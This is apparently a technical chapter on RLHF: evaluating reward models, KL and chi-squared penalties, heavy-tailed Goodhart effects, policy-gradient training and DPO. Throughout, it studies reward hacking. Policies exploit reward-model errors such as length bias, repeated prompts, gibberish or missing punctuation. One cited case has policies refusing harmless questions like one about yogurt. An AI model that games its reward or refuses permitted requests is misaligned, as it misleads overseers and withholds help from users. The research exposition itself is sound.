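Optimising against two equally accurate reward models can give very different results. Suppose true reward and length are independent and normally distributed across responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. Model A's score is the true reward plus 0.325 times a standard normal random number drawn separately for each response. Model B's score is the true reward plus 0.325 times the length. Each model misranks 10% of pairs, but B's mistakes always favour the longer response.

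A and B are equally good for choosing among a fixed set of responses. When either model picks the best of 16, the chosen response has an average true reward of 1.68, compared with 1.77 for a perfect model. Policy training, however, can change the responses themselves. If the policy learns to write answers three standard deviations longer, B's score rises by almost 1 on every prompt with no gain in quality. The policy can't exploit A through any such general pattern, because A's errors are unrelated across prompts. A policy that could memorise the score of every possible response would exploit both models, but a network trained on a sample of responses mostly learns patterns that carry over between prompts.

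Splitting the test pairs by whether the better response is the longer one distinguishes reward models A and B. A is right on 90% of the pairs in each group. B is right on all the pairs where the better response is longer, but on only 80% of those where it is shorter. This check works only for features that developers think to examine.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a real error of this kind. Policies that gave most weight to harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and the harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores. A second reward model, not used in training, penalised them. The problem did not arise on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was correct. A test set of only harmful prompts would therefore have missed it.

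### Whose responses the test uses

Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the test responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, treated the scores of an existing reward model as the true reward so they could measure accuracy exactly. They then fitted five new reward models. One was trained only on comparisons between responses from the policy they were about to train, another only on responses by other models from a public dataset, and the remaining three on mixtures of the two.

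The reward model fitted on the policy's own responses ranked 66.0% of such pairs correctly, compared with 58.7% for the one fitted on the public dataset. On the public dataset's responses, the first model scored 63.0% and the second 76.2%. A developer who tested only on the public data would have chosen the reward model that was worst at judging the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's tended to train policies poorly.

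### RewardBench 2

Most developers begin with a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Most benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later apply to the trained policy, which can overstate how well a reward model predicts the policy's results.

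Most prompts have one correct and three incorrect responses, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the correct one highest. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of these prompts. A reward model that had an independent 90% chance of ranking the correct response above each incorrect one would succeed on 73% of them.

Five of the six domains work this way: factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u) and keeping to the question. Malik and colleagues favoured checkable correctness over human preference. For instance, a program checks whether answers follow the precise instructions, and people checked every mathematics example by hand. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and is the only one that tests the size of score differences. A reward model's result on Ties depends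 on whether it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

The best reward model scored 84.1 overall on the new benchmark but only 66.3 on precise instructions. The leading models on the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new one.

To see whether these scores predict anything useful, Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-N. They generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, let each of 113 reward models pick one, and graded the picks. The correlation between benchmark score and average grade was 0.87. They used a fairly weak model to generate the responses, because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

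They then trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning and averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table below, the best-of-16 and PPO columns are averages over different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
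|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, with base model and training prompts matching the policy's | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three, trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three, with a different base model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two, with different training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine matched reward models, those with higher benchmark scores did not visibly produce better policies. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, and the one that scored 49.8 produced a better policy than the one that scored 68.5. The correlation across the nine is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Adding the three models with reversed labels raises it to 0.88. A benchmark can therefore correlate strongly with policy quality across a wide range of reward models and still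 not help in choosing among decent ones.

The three reward models with a different base model were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16, yet PPO with them barely improved on the starting policy. A second setting of the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model, or of closely related models, somewhat higher than other reward models do, but they did not establish that this caused the poor PPO results. They tested only five mismatched models and one starting policy, so the size of the effect in other settings is uncertain. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

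### Why best-of-N is the easier test

Picking the best of 16 responses makes any given response at most 16 times as probable as before. The density ratio is therefore at most 16, and by the bound in the previous section the average overrating is at most √16 = 4 times the root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary responses. Policy training has no built-in limit on this ratio, so a reward model can be adequate for picking the best of 16 responses but fail when a policy is trained against it.

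Fang and colleagues observed this directly when they compared their two Bradley–Terry models with a Gaussian reward model, which predicts both a mean and a variance for each response's reward. They used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. The three models they compared performed about equally well in best-of-N. During PPO, quality fell quickly under the majority-vote model and the Gaussian model, but not under the model trained on vote shares.

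Calibration does not fully explain the result, since the Gaussian model's Brier score on the human-preference benchmark was 0.242, nearly as good as the 0.236 of the model that held up. Giving the Gaussian model rough labels of whether each response was poor, ordinary or good made training stable. These labels fix the scale of the means and variances, which comparisons alone leave undetermined. The evidence comes from one small policy and an artificial judge, so it shows that reward models can differ in this way, but not how often they do.

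### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

An accurate reward model can also fail because it gives the policy too little to learn from. Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses, so it measures how far apart the reward model scores the responses the policy is likely to write.

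To see why this matters, consider a policy with one adjustable parameter θ_y for each response y, where π(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y). Leaving out the KL penalty, the slope of the policy's value under the reward model is

∂Ĵ/∂θ_y = π(y) × ( r̂(y) − the average of r̂ under π ).

The slope is small if the policy rarely writes y or if the score of y is close to average. When all the likely responses have similar scores, every slope is small and training hardly changes the policy.

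Razin and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's score. A small slope at the start is not enough to prove this, since the slope might grow quickly. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, which keeps the slope from growing fast.

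Suppose a policy writes three responses about equally often, with true rewards of 0, 0.8 and 0.9, and a fourth once in a million times, with a true reward of 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 1, which ranks them all correctly but gives a variance of only 0.00007. A second model scores them 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 1. It misranks one of the six pairs, but its variance is about 2,400 times larger, so the theorem's minimum time is about 13 times shorter. Training with the second model can quickly move the policy away from the worst response, and the misranking lowers the true reward by at most 0.1. Stretching the first model's scores to run from 0 to 1 would only quadruple its variance, because most of the range lies between the three common responses and the one the policy almost never writes.

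Multiplying the scores by a large number does not fix the problem either, because developers estimate the slope from samples and multiplication enlarges the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern.

Theorem 2 shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it rise fast. The inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than everything else and orders the rest wrongly. Theorem 3 shows that which of two reward models raises the true reward faster can depend on the starting policy, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Both theorems assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, which no language model has.

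Experiments suggest that the effect carries over to real language models. Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with their five reward models, and with a sixth that kept the true reward's ranking but moved the scores closer together. After one round of training, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, partly because the sixth model was designed to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

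In the first two rounds, optimising against one of the fitted reward models even worked better than optimising against the true reward, whose variance was 0.26 compared with up to 0.63 for the fitted models. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the fitted models and sometimes fell. High variance also doesn't help when the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, optimising against the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward.

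*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful ranking errors, because some ranking errors do no harm to policy training. Across three families of language models, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Searching for a reward model's errors

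Fixed test sets contain few of the strange responses that optimisation may produce. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy specifically to find them. Its reward is

r̂₁(x, y) − λ r̂₂(x, y),

where r̂₁ is the reward model under test, r̂₂ is a second reward model and λ is greater than 1. The formula applies only to responses that r̂₁ scores above the starting policy's average for that prompt, and all others receive a lower reward. The search therefore looks for responses that the first model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

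They attacked three of the best reward models on RewardBench and asked people to judge 50 pairs of responses for each. In 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs, the three models preferred the response that people thought was worse. An older attack, which replaces words with synonyms, succeeded in at most 20%. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

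These rates measure how easily a targeted search finds errors, and ordinary training is a less targeted search. When Bukharin and colleagues used ordinary training but ran it for three times as long as was best for the policy's quality, 18% to 24% of the policy's responses exploited errors in the same three reward models. The targeted search also cannot find an error that both reward models share.

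Developers can retrain the reward model on the adversarial responses that the search finds. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response as the winner and an adversarial one as the loser, and fitted the reward model again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. The retrained model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, only slightly above the ordinary model's 83.3, but policies could train against it for two to three times as many steps before their quality stopped improving. The procedure took three times the computation of ordinary RLHF.

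### What a good score justifies

A very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model. A high score justifies using the model to choose among a few responses, if the prompts and responses resemble those in the benchmark. Before training a policy against the model, developers need evidence from conditions closer to the intended use.

Matching the benchmark to the task can make its scores better predictors of policy performance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark of questions about ten cultures and trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on their benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the policies did on cultural tests, compared with less than 10% for scores on a translated general benchmark. Some of that 60% may reflect how widely the 17 reward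 models differed in quality, as with the reversed labels in the RewardBench 2 experiment.

Matching the task does not always help so clearly. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark of personal preferences predicts the results of policy training better than earlier ones, but the rank correlation was only 0.37 across six reward models, which is too few to distinguish it from zero. They argue that the ranking is reliable because each reward model's accuracy is measured on about a thousand pairs, but this makes the individual accuracies precise without adding models to the correlation.

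The closest test to optimisation that needs no training uses the policy's own responses. Developers sample pairs of responses from the starting policy on the prompts they will train on, have people compare them, and check the reward model's accuracy separately for long and short answers, refusals and other likely sources of systematic error. They can also use these samples to estimate the reward variance without any labels. This test covers only the policy before its first update. Bukharin and colleagues regard the number of training steps before quality starts to fall as the only reliable measure of robustness so far, and measuring it requires running the optimisation.

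## Optimising the policy and keeping it near the starting model

Once they have a reward model, developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with x from the prompt distribution and y from π.

The exact maximiser has a simple formula, and most of the theory assumes that training finds it. The formula shows that the KL penalty protects against reward error less well than developers might hope. Recent work shows that training can take an extremely long time to get close to the maximiser.

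### The policy that maximises the penalised score

For each prompt, reweight the reference policy by the exponential of the score:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂ = β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

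E[ β log Z(x) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise. So π_β maximises the objective, and any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π_β.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Score | Reference policy | π_β at β = 1 | π_β at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
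| B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| C | 4 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Halving β squares every factor exp(r̂/β), so the probability of C rises from 32% to 95%. C's density ratio is then 95, while the KL divergence is only about 4.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Now suppose the score for C is a mistake and C's true reward is 0. The reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is √(0.01 × 4²) = 0.4. Training at β = 0.5 raises the average score from 0.13 to 3.82, but the average true reward falls from 0.09 to 0.02.

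### Why the KL divergence misses large density ratios

The bound on how much a reward model overrates a policy depends on the average squared density ratio over the data. If people compared responses from the reference policy, this average equals

C(π) = E[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], with y from π.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio, and the logarithm hardly changes when a large ratio becomes much larger. In the example, C(π) is about 90 at β = 0.5, so the bound on the overrating is √90 × 0.4 ≈ 3.8, which matches the actual overrating.

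A policy with a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy can have a much larger density ratio. A policy that restricts itself to the best eighth of the reference policy's responses has a KL divergence of 2.1 and a density ratio of 8. A policy that gives a one-in-a-million response a tenth of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a KL divergence of 1.1, but its density ratio for that response is 100,000. A limit on KL can therefore rule out the first policy and allow the second, even if the reward model badly overrates the rare response.

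*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge. The penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit the reward model's errors, but the objective still rewards exploiting them.

### Penalising the density ratio directly

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is (C(π) − 1)/2. To see why it helps, let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data. The reward model overrates the chosen policy π̂ by at most ε√C(π̂), and for any β > 0

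ε√C(π̂) ≤ β C(π̂) + ε²/(4β).

If the objective deducts β C(π) from each policy's score, the deduction cancels the first term on the right. The penalised score is then a pessimistic estimate of the policy's value, apart from the small term ε²/(4β). Putting this into the regret decomposition gives, for any comparison policy π°,

regret ≤ ε√C(π°) + β C(π°) + ε²/(4β).

The bound no longer contains C(π̂), so the data need to cover only the comparison policy. The best choice, β = ε/(2√C(π°)), makes the bound 2ε√C(π°). For example, if ε = 0.1 and C(π°) = 4, the regret is at most 0.4. This argument fails for the KL penalty, because no multiple of the KL divergence grows as fast as √C(π) when the density ratio becomes very large.

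The main theorem of Huang, Zhan and colleagues has the same three terms, with ε² replaced by a bound that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and that the policy class contains the best policy under the penalty. They prove guarantees of this kind for both ordinary two-stage RLHF and a method that needs no separate reward model.

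Their penalty adds the KL divergence to the chi-squared divergence, mainly because the second method requires every response to keep a positive probability. Under this mixed penalty, the density ratio z of each response satisfies

z + log z = (r̂ − a constant for the prompt)/β.

With KL alone, the left side is log z, so the ratio z grows exponentially with the score. Under the mixed penalty, large ratios grow only in proportion to the score. If scores range over 4 units and β is 0.5, the largest ratio is on the order of 1 + 4/0.5 = 9, compared with exp(8), or about 3,000, under KL alone.

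For the three responses above, the mixed penalty at β = 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 75%, 18% and 7%. A KL penalty with β of about 2 also gives C 7%, but it gives B only 13%. At the same probability for the rare response, the mixed penalty lets the policy move further towards a response that people compared more often.

The guarantee has practical limits. Its constant includes exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. At R = 5, exp(2R) is about 22,000. The best β depends on C(π°), which developers usually don't know. A default β that ignores C(π°) gives a bound proportional to C(π°) rather than to its square root.

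The improvement over KL is large in the worst case. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a problem in which the regret of the exact KL solution falls only as 1/log n, even with the best β, while the regret of their method falls as 1/√n. Halving the regret reached with 1,000 comparisons would take a million comparisons at the first rate and 4,000 at the second. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds KL strictly worse in the worst case, but notes that the two divergences stay close when the policy can't move far from the reference.

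Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested the penalties on Reddit summaries, using methods that train directly on preference comparisons. With an ordinary penalty weight and one pass through the data, the win rates were 56.5% for the mixed penalty and 55.8% for KL, a difference within the margin of error. With a tenth of that weight and four passes, the win rates were 51.6% for the mixed penalty and 0.5% for KL. So the mixed penalty mostly made training less sensitive to poor settings and did not clearly raise the best result.

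### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty can fail more completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

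To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t and scale up all responses that score above it until their total probability is c/t. Each of these responses scores at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average score. If q(t) was their original probability, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[ (c/t)/q(t) ].

With c = 10 and a heavy tail, q(t) = t⁻³, the KL divergence is 0.15 for a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0024 for a threshold of 100,000, so a higher threshold gives the same gain with a smaller KL divergence. With the same c and an exponential tail, q(t) = exp(−t), the KL divergence is about 10 at both thresholds.

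If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same true value, so its score can be enormous without any real improvement. The exact solution π_β doesn't exist in this case either, because Z(x) is infinite for every β.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow, possibly along with the true reward. They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts β to keep it near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Under such training, a policy whose score is already very high can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up some ordinary quality.

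Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true value grows without limit as β falls if the error is independent of the true reward, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Because exp(r̂/β) is the product of a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error, independence means that reweighting raises the true reward as much as it would without any error. Strictly, the tails must also be light enough for Z(x) to stay finite at every β, which excludes exponential tails.

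Light tails without independence are not enough, even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes normally distributed errors only on responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Nearly all the highest scores then go to these mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of responses scoring above a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, but their conclusion holds because stronger selection still eventually stops helping.

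The reward models tested so far appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in score. They conclude that when optimising against such reward models lowers quality, the likely reason is that the errors depend on the true reward. But two reward models are a small sample, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

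A penalty that depends on the density ratio itself also blocks the heavy-tailed construction. For the tail t⁻³, C(π) is about 100,000 at a threshold of 1,000 and 10 million at 100,000, so the chi-squared penalty on these policies grows as their KL penalty shrinks. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) generalise this using Rényi divergences, a family that includes log C(π) and approaches the KL divergence at one end. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on a Rényi divergence keeps the average score finite. In their experiments with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and with planted token exploits, the Rényi penalties that give more weight to large ratios reduced score inflation compared with KL.

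### Estimating and clipping the penalty

Developers cannot sum over all possible responses, so they estimate the KL divergence from responses the policy generates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty at each token is β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the policy and the starting model.

Some responses have extreme log ratios, which make the estimate noisy, so developers often clip each ratio to a range from −τ to τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error together with the error of the reward model. Let ℓ be the log ratio of a response, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a policy fixed in advance and evaluated on m prompts with K responses each, the estimated objective differs from the true one by at most

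(1 + 2βτ) a + ε√C(π) + β E[ the amount by which |ℓ| exceeds τ ],

with probability at least 1 − δ, where a = √( log(4/δ)/(2m) ) + √( log(4/δ)/(2mK) ).

The first term, sampling error, is 0.21 with 1,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and 95% confidence. Four times as many prompts would halve it, while unlimited responses to the same prompts would reduce it only to 0.14. The middle term is the familiar bound on reward error, with C(π) extended to cover differences between the prompts used for the comparisons and those used later.

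The last term comes from clipping, and evaluating more responses does not reduce it. A larger τ reduces it but increases the sampling error. Tang and colleagues show that their bound is smallest when τ clips a fraction 2a of the responses, which is 14% in this example and 1.4% with a hundred times as many prompts. The guarantee holds only if τ is fixed in advance, so they regard choosing it from the same evaluation data as a heuristic.

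Clipping also weakens the penalty where the reward model is least reliable. Once a response's log ratio exceeds τ (a density ratio of about 20 when τ = 3), making the response more probable does not increase its penalty. For the three-response policy at β = 0.5, clipping at τ = 3 would remove 0.74 of a penalty of about 2.1. The theorem treats this as an error in the objective but does not cover the effects of training a policy against the clipped version.

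### How policy-gradient training works

The policy discussed so far is the exact maximiser. In practice, developers approximate it by changing the model's parameters in small steps, using algorithms called policy-gradient methods.

**REINFORCE**, which dates from 1992, is the simplest. The policy writes a response y to a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and subtracting the KL penalty gives a number R. The algorithm then changes the parameters by

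learning rate × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x).

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of y fastest. A response that scores above the baseline b therefore becomes more probable, and one that scores below it becomes less probable. The baseline is typically an estimate of the average score for the prompt. It reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction, which is the gradient of the penalised objective.

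**PPO** takes several steps on each batch of responses, because generating text is expensive. A second network, the value model, predicts the final score from the text written so far. Comparing the outcome with this prediction gives an advantage A for each token, which says how much better the result was than expected. PPO then computes the ratio w between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the response, and maximises the smaller of

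w × A and clip(w) × A,

where clip(w) keeps the ratio within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If A is positive, raising w above 1.2 brings no further gain, and if A is negative, neither does lowering it below 0.8. This clipping limits movement away from the policy that wrote the current batch. Over many batches the policy can still move far from the starting model, so PPO's clipping does not replace the KL penalty.

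**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) does not use a value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline. If four summaries score 0.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0, the average is 0.6 and their advantages are −0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6. The original version also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO without this normalisation is REINFORCE with a group-average baseline when developers take one step per batch, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out.

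Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* says these algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit each update. PPO needs four large models in memory (the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model), while the other two need three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says PPO only approximately optimises the KL-penalised objective.

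### Rising reward and a disappearing best response

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that the gap between the trained policy and the maximiser can persist for an extremely long time. They measure a starting model by its response coverage, the average over prompts of

1 / π(an optimal response | x).

This is the expected number of samples needed to draw an optimal response, so lower is better. Their construction has one prompt, a starting model whose response coverage is at most 6, and a separate parameter for each response. They also give REINFORCE the exact gradient, which removes sampling noise.

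Even so, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best reward and stay there grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Here ε is the allowed shortfall, not the reward model's error. Dividing ε by four doubles the exponent, which roughly squares the number of steps. During the first phase, the average reward rises at every step while the probability of the optimal response falls towards zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

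A smaller example shows how the average reward can rise while the best response becomes less likely. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a second has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2, and thousands of responses with reward 0 share the remaining 1/3. The average reward is 0.617. With one parameter per response, each parameter rises in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. This product is 0.06 for the best response and 0.14 for the second, because the second is three times as common. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward is 0.640, but the best response's probability has dropped from 16.7% to 16.3%.

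If training continues in the same way, the probability of the best response falls to about 12% after 10 steps, 6% after 30 and 2% after 100, and it recovers only much later. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the decline continues until the policy almost never writes the optimal response. The slope then nearly vanishes, much as it does when a reward model gives all the likely responses similar scores. A developer could mistake the resulting plateau in reward for convergence, yet 20 samples from the starting model would include an optimal response about 97% of the time.

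A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty weight must be of order ε to allow a policy whose reward is within ε of the best, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the best response has become exponentially rare. The theorem describes a worst case and does not show how often this case arises with language models.

### Resetting the reference

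A strong KL penalty would prevent the collapse but keep the policy close to its starting point. Huang, Jiang and colleagues therefore analyse training in rounds, each with a strong penalty for moving away from the current reference policy. The policy trained in one round becomes the reference for the next.

If each round finds its exact maximiser, the reweighting factors multiply. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

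π_ref(y | x) exp( k r̂(x, y)/β ),

where π_ref is the original starting model. The probability of the highest-scoring responses never falls along this path, and the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most β log(C_base)/k, where C_base is the response coverage of the starting model.

Real training only approximates the maximiser in each round. The guarantee still holds, with C_base replaced by 2C_base, if every round ends close enough to its maximiser, but the required accuracy is very high. With C_base = 6, β = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.01, the theorem calls for 249 rounds, each ending within a KL divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ of its maximiser. Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch. The theorem supports resetting in principle, but it does not cover rounds this short.

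For policies and rewards that are linear in fixed features, they prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets need a number of samples and steps that grows only polynomially in C_base and 1/ε. The same holds for methods that fit log density ratios to rewards by least squares, including simplified versions of those used to train the Kimi models. In their analysis of PPO, the KL penalty makes each round easier to optimise, while clipping limits how many samples the algorithm needs when probability ratios become large.

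### What resetting does to reward error

Resetting the reference also means that the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the data. By the formula above, k exact rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/k. Two rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the three-response policy in the β = 0.5 column, where the mistaken response has a probability of 95%. Each round moves the policy only about 0.9 nats from its current reference, but the final policy is 4.2 nats from the starting model. Developers who monitor only the KL divergence from the latest reference would miss most of this movement.

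Experiments favour resetting more than this argument suggests. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved the results of RLHF on Reddit summaries. They explain that resets lead training to flatter regions of the objective, where small changes in the parameters hardly alter the score and where they found the reward model to be more accurate. Their theoretical argument for this link assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and it does not rule out flat regions where the reward model is wrong. Resetting may therefore offer some protection in practice, but the penalised objective does not guarantee it.

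Ackermann and colleagues and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* both report that some developers now omit the KL penalty when a rule or verifier supplies the reward. Such a reward does not depend on a model fitted to one set of responses, so distribution shift is less of a concern, although a policy can still exploit a badly written rule. Success in these cases is weak evidence that omitting the penalty would be safe with a learned reward model.

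### Analyses that take the reward as given

The theorems of Huang, Jiang and colleagues assume the reward is known. If developers run the method on a fitted reward model, the guarantees apply to Ĵ, and C_base measures how often the starting model writes the responses that the *reward model* scores highest.

This lets us add the first-stage error. As the number of exact rounds grows, the policy approaches the starting model restricted to its highest-scoring responses. The average density ratio C(π) of that limiting policy equals C_base, and C(π) is no larger after any finite number of rounds. If people compared responses from the starting model, the overrating is therefore at most √C_base times the reward model's root-mean-square error. With C_base = 6, resetting would amplify the error by at most a factor of about 2.4. But C_base is large if the reward model mistakenly gives a rare response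 the highest score. In the three-response example, C_base is 100 and the factor is 10.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, also assume that the true reward of every response is available. They study how well a policy trained on n prompts performs on new ones, mainly using algorithmic stability. If replacing one training prompt hardly changes the trained policy's objective on any prompt, the policy can't depend much on the particular training prompts, so its performance on them predicts its performance on new prompts well.

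They assume that the reward is linear in fixed features and that, as the number of prompts grows, the training features span nearly everything a new prompt might require. The shortfall of a policy at a stationary point, where the slope of the training objective is zero, then shrinks as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For T steps of gradient ascent, they add a term that shrinks as T^(−1/4), or as T^(−1/8) when the gradients come from random samples. Halving this term takes 16 times as many steps in the first case and 256 times as many in the second.

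These rates need not conflict with coverage collapse. Li and colleagues' bound divides the optimisation error by measures of how much the features vary across the policy's responses. When a policy almost never writes the best response, this variation can be tiny, which makes the bound large.

Because the rewards are exact, training on more prompts can bring the policy as close to the best one as desired. With a fitted reward model r̂, the same training would converge to the best policy under r̂, and more prompts without new comparisons would not reduce the error in r̂.

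## Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

In the two-stage method, the reward model exists mainly to train the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons with an ordinary supervised loss. DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as the two-stage method, and under some conditions both methods have the same solution. Those conditions rarely hold exactly, and the two-stage method has done better in most published studies that compare them.

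### Deriving the loss

If a policy π is the exact maximiser of the KL-penalised objective for some reward r, we can rearrange the formula for that maximiser to recover the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

The normalising sum Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model:

The probability that response y⁺ is preferred to y⁻ for a prompt x is modelled as P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r_π(x, y⁺) − r_π(x, y⁻) ), where σ is the logistic function and the reward r_π(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] is computed from the policy π and the reference policy π_ref.

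The function r_π is the policy's implicit reward. DPO minimises the sum of −log σ( r_π(x, y⁺) − r_π(x, y⁻) ) over the comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that this is maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, with the log density ratio in place of a separate reward function. Training needs neither a value model nor new responses.

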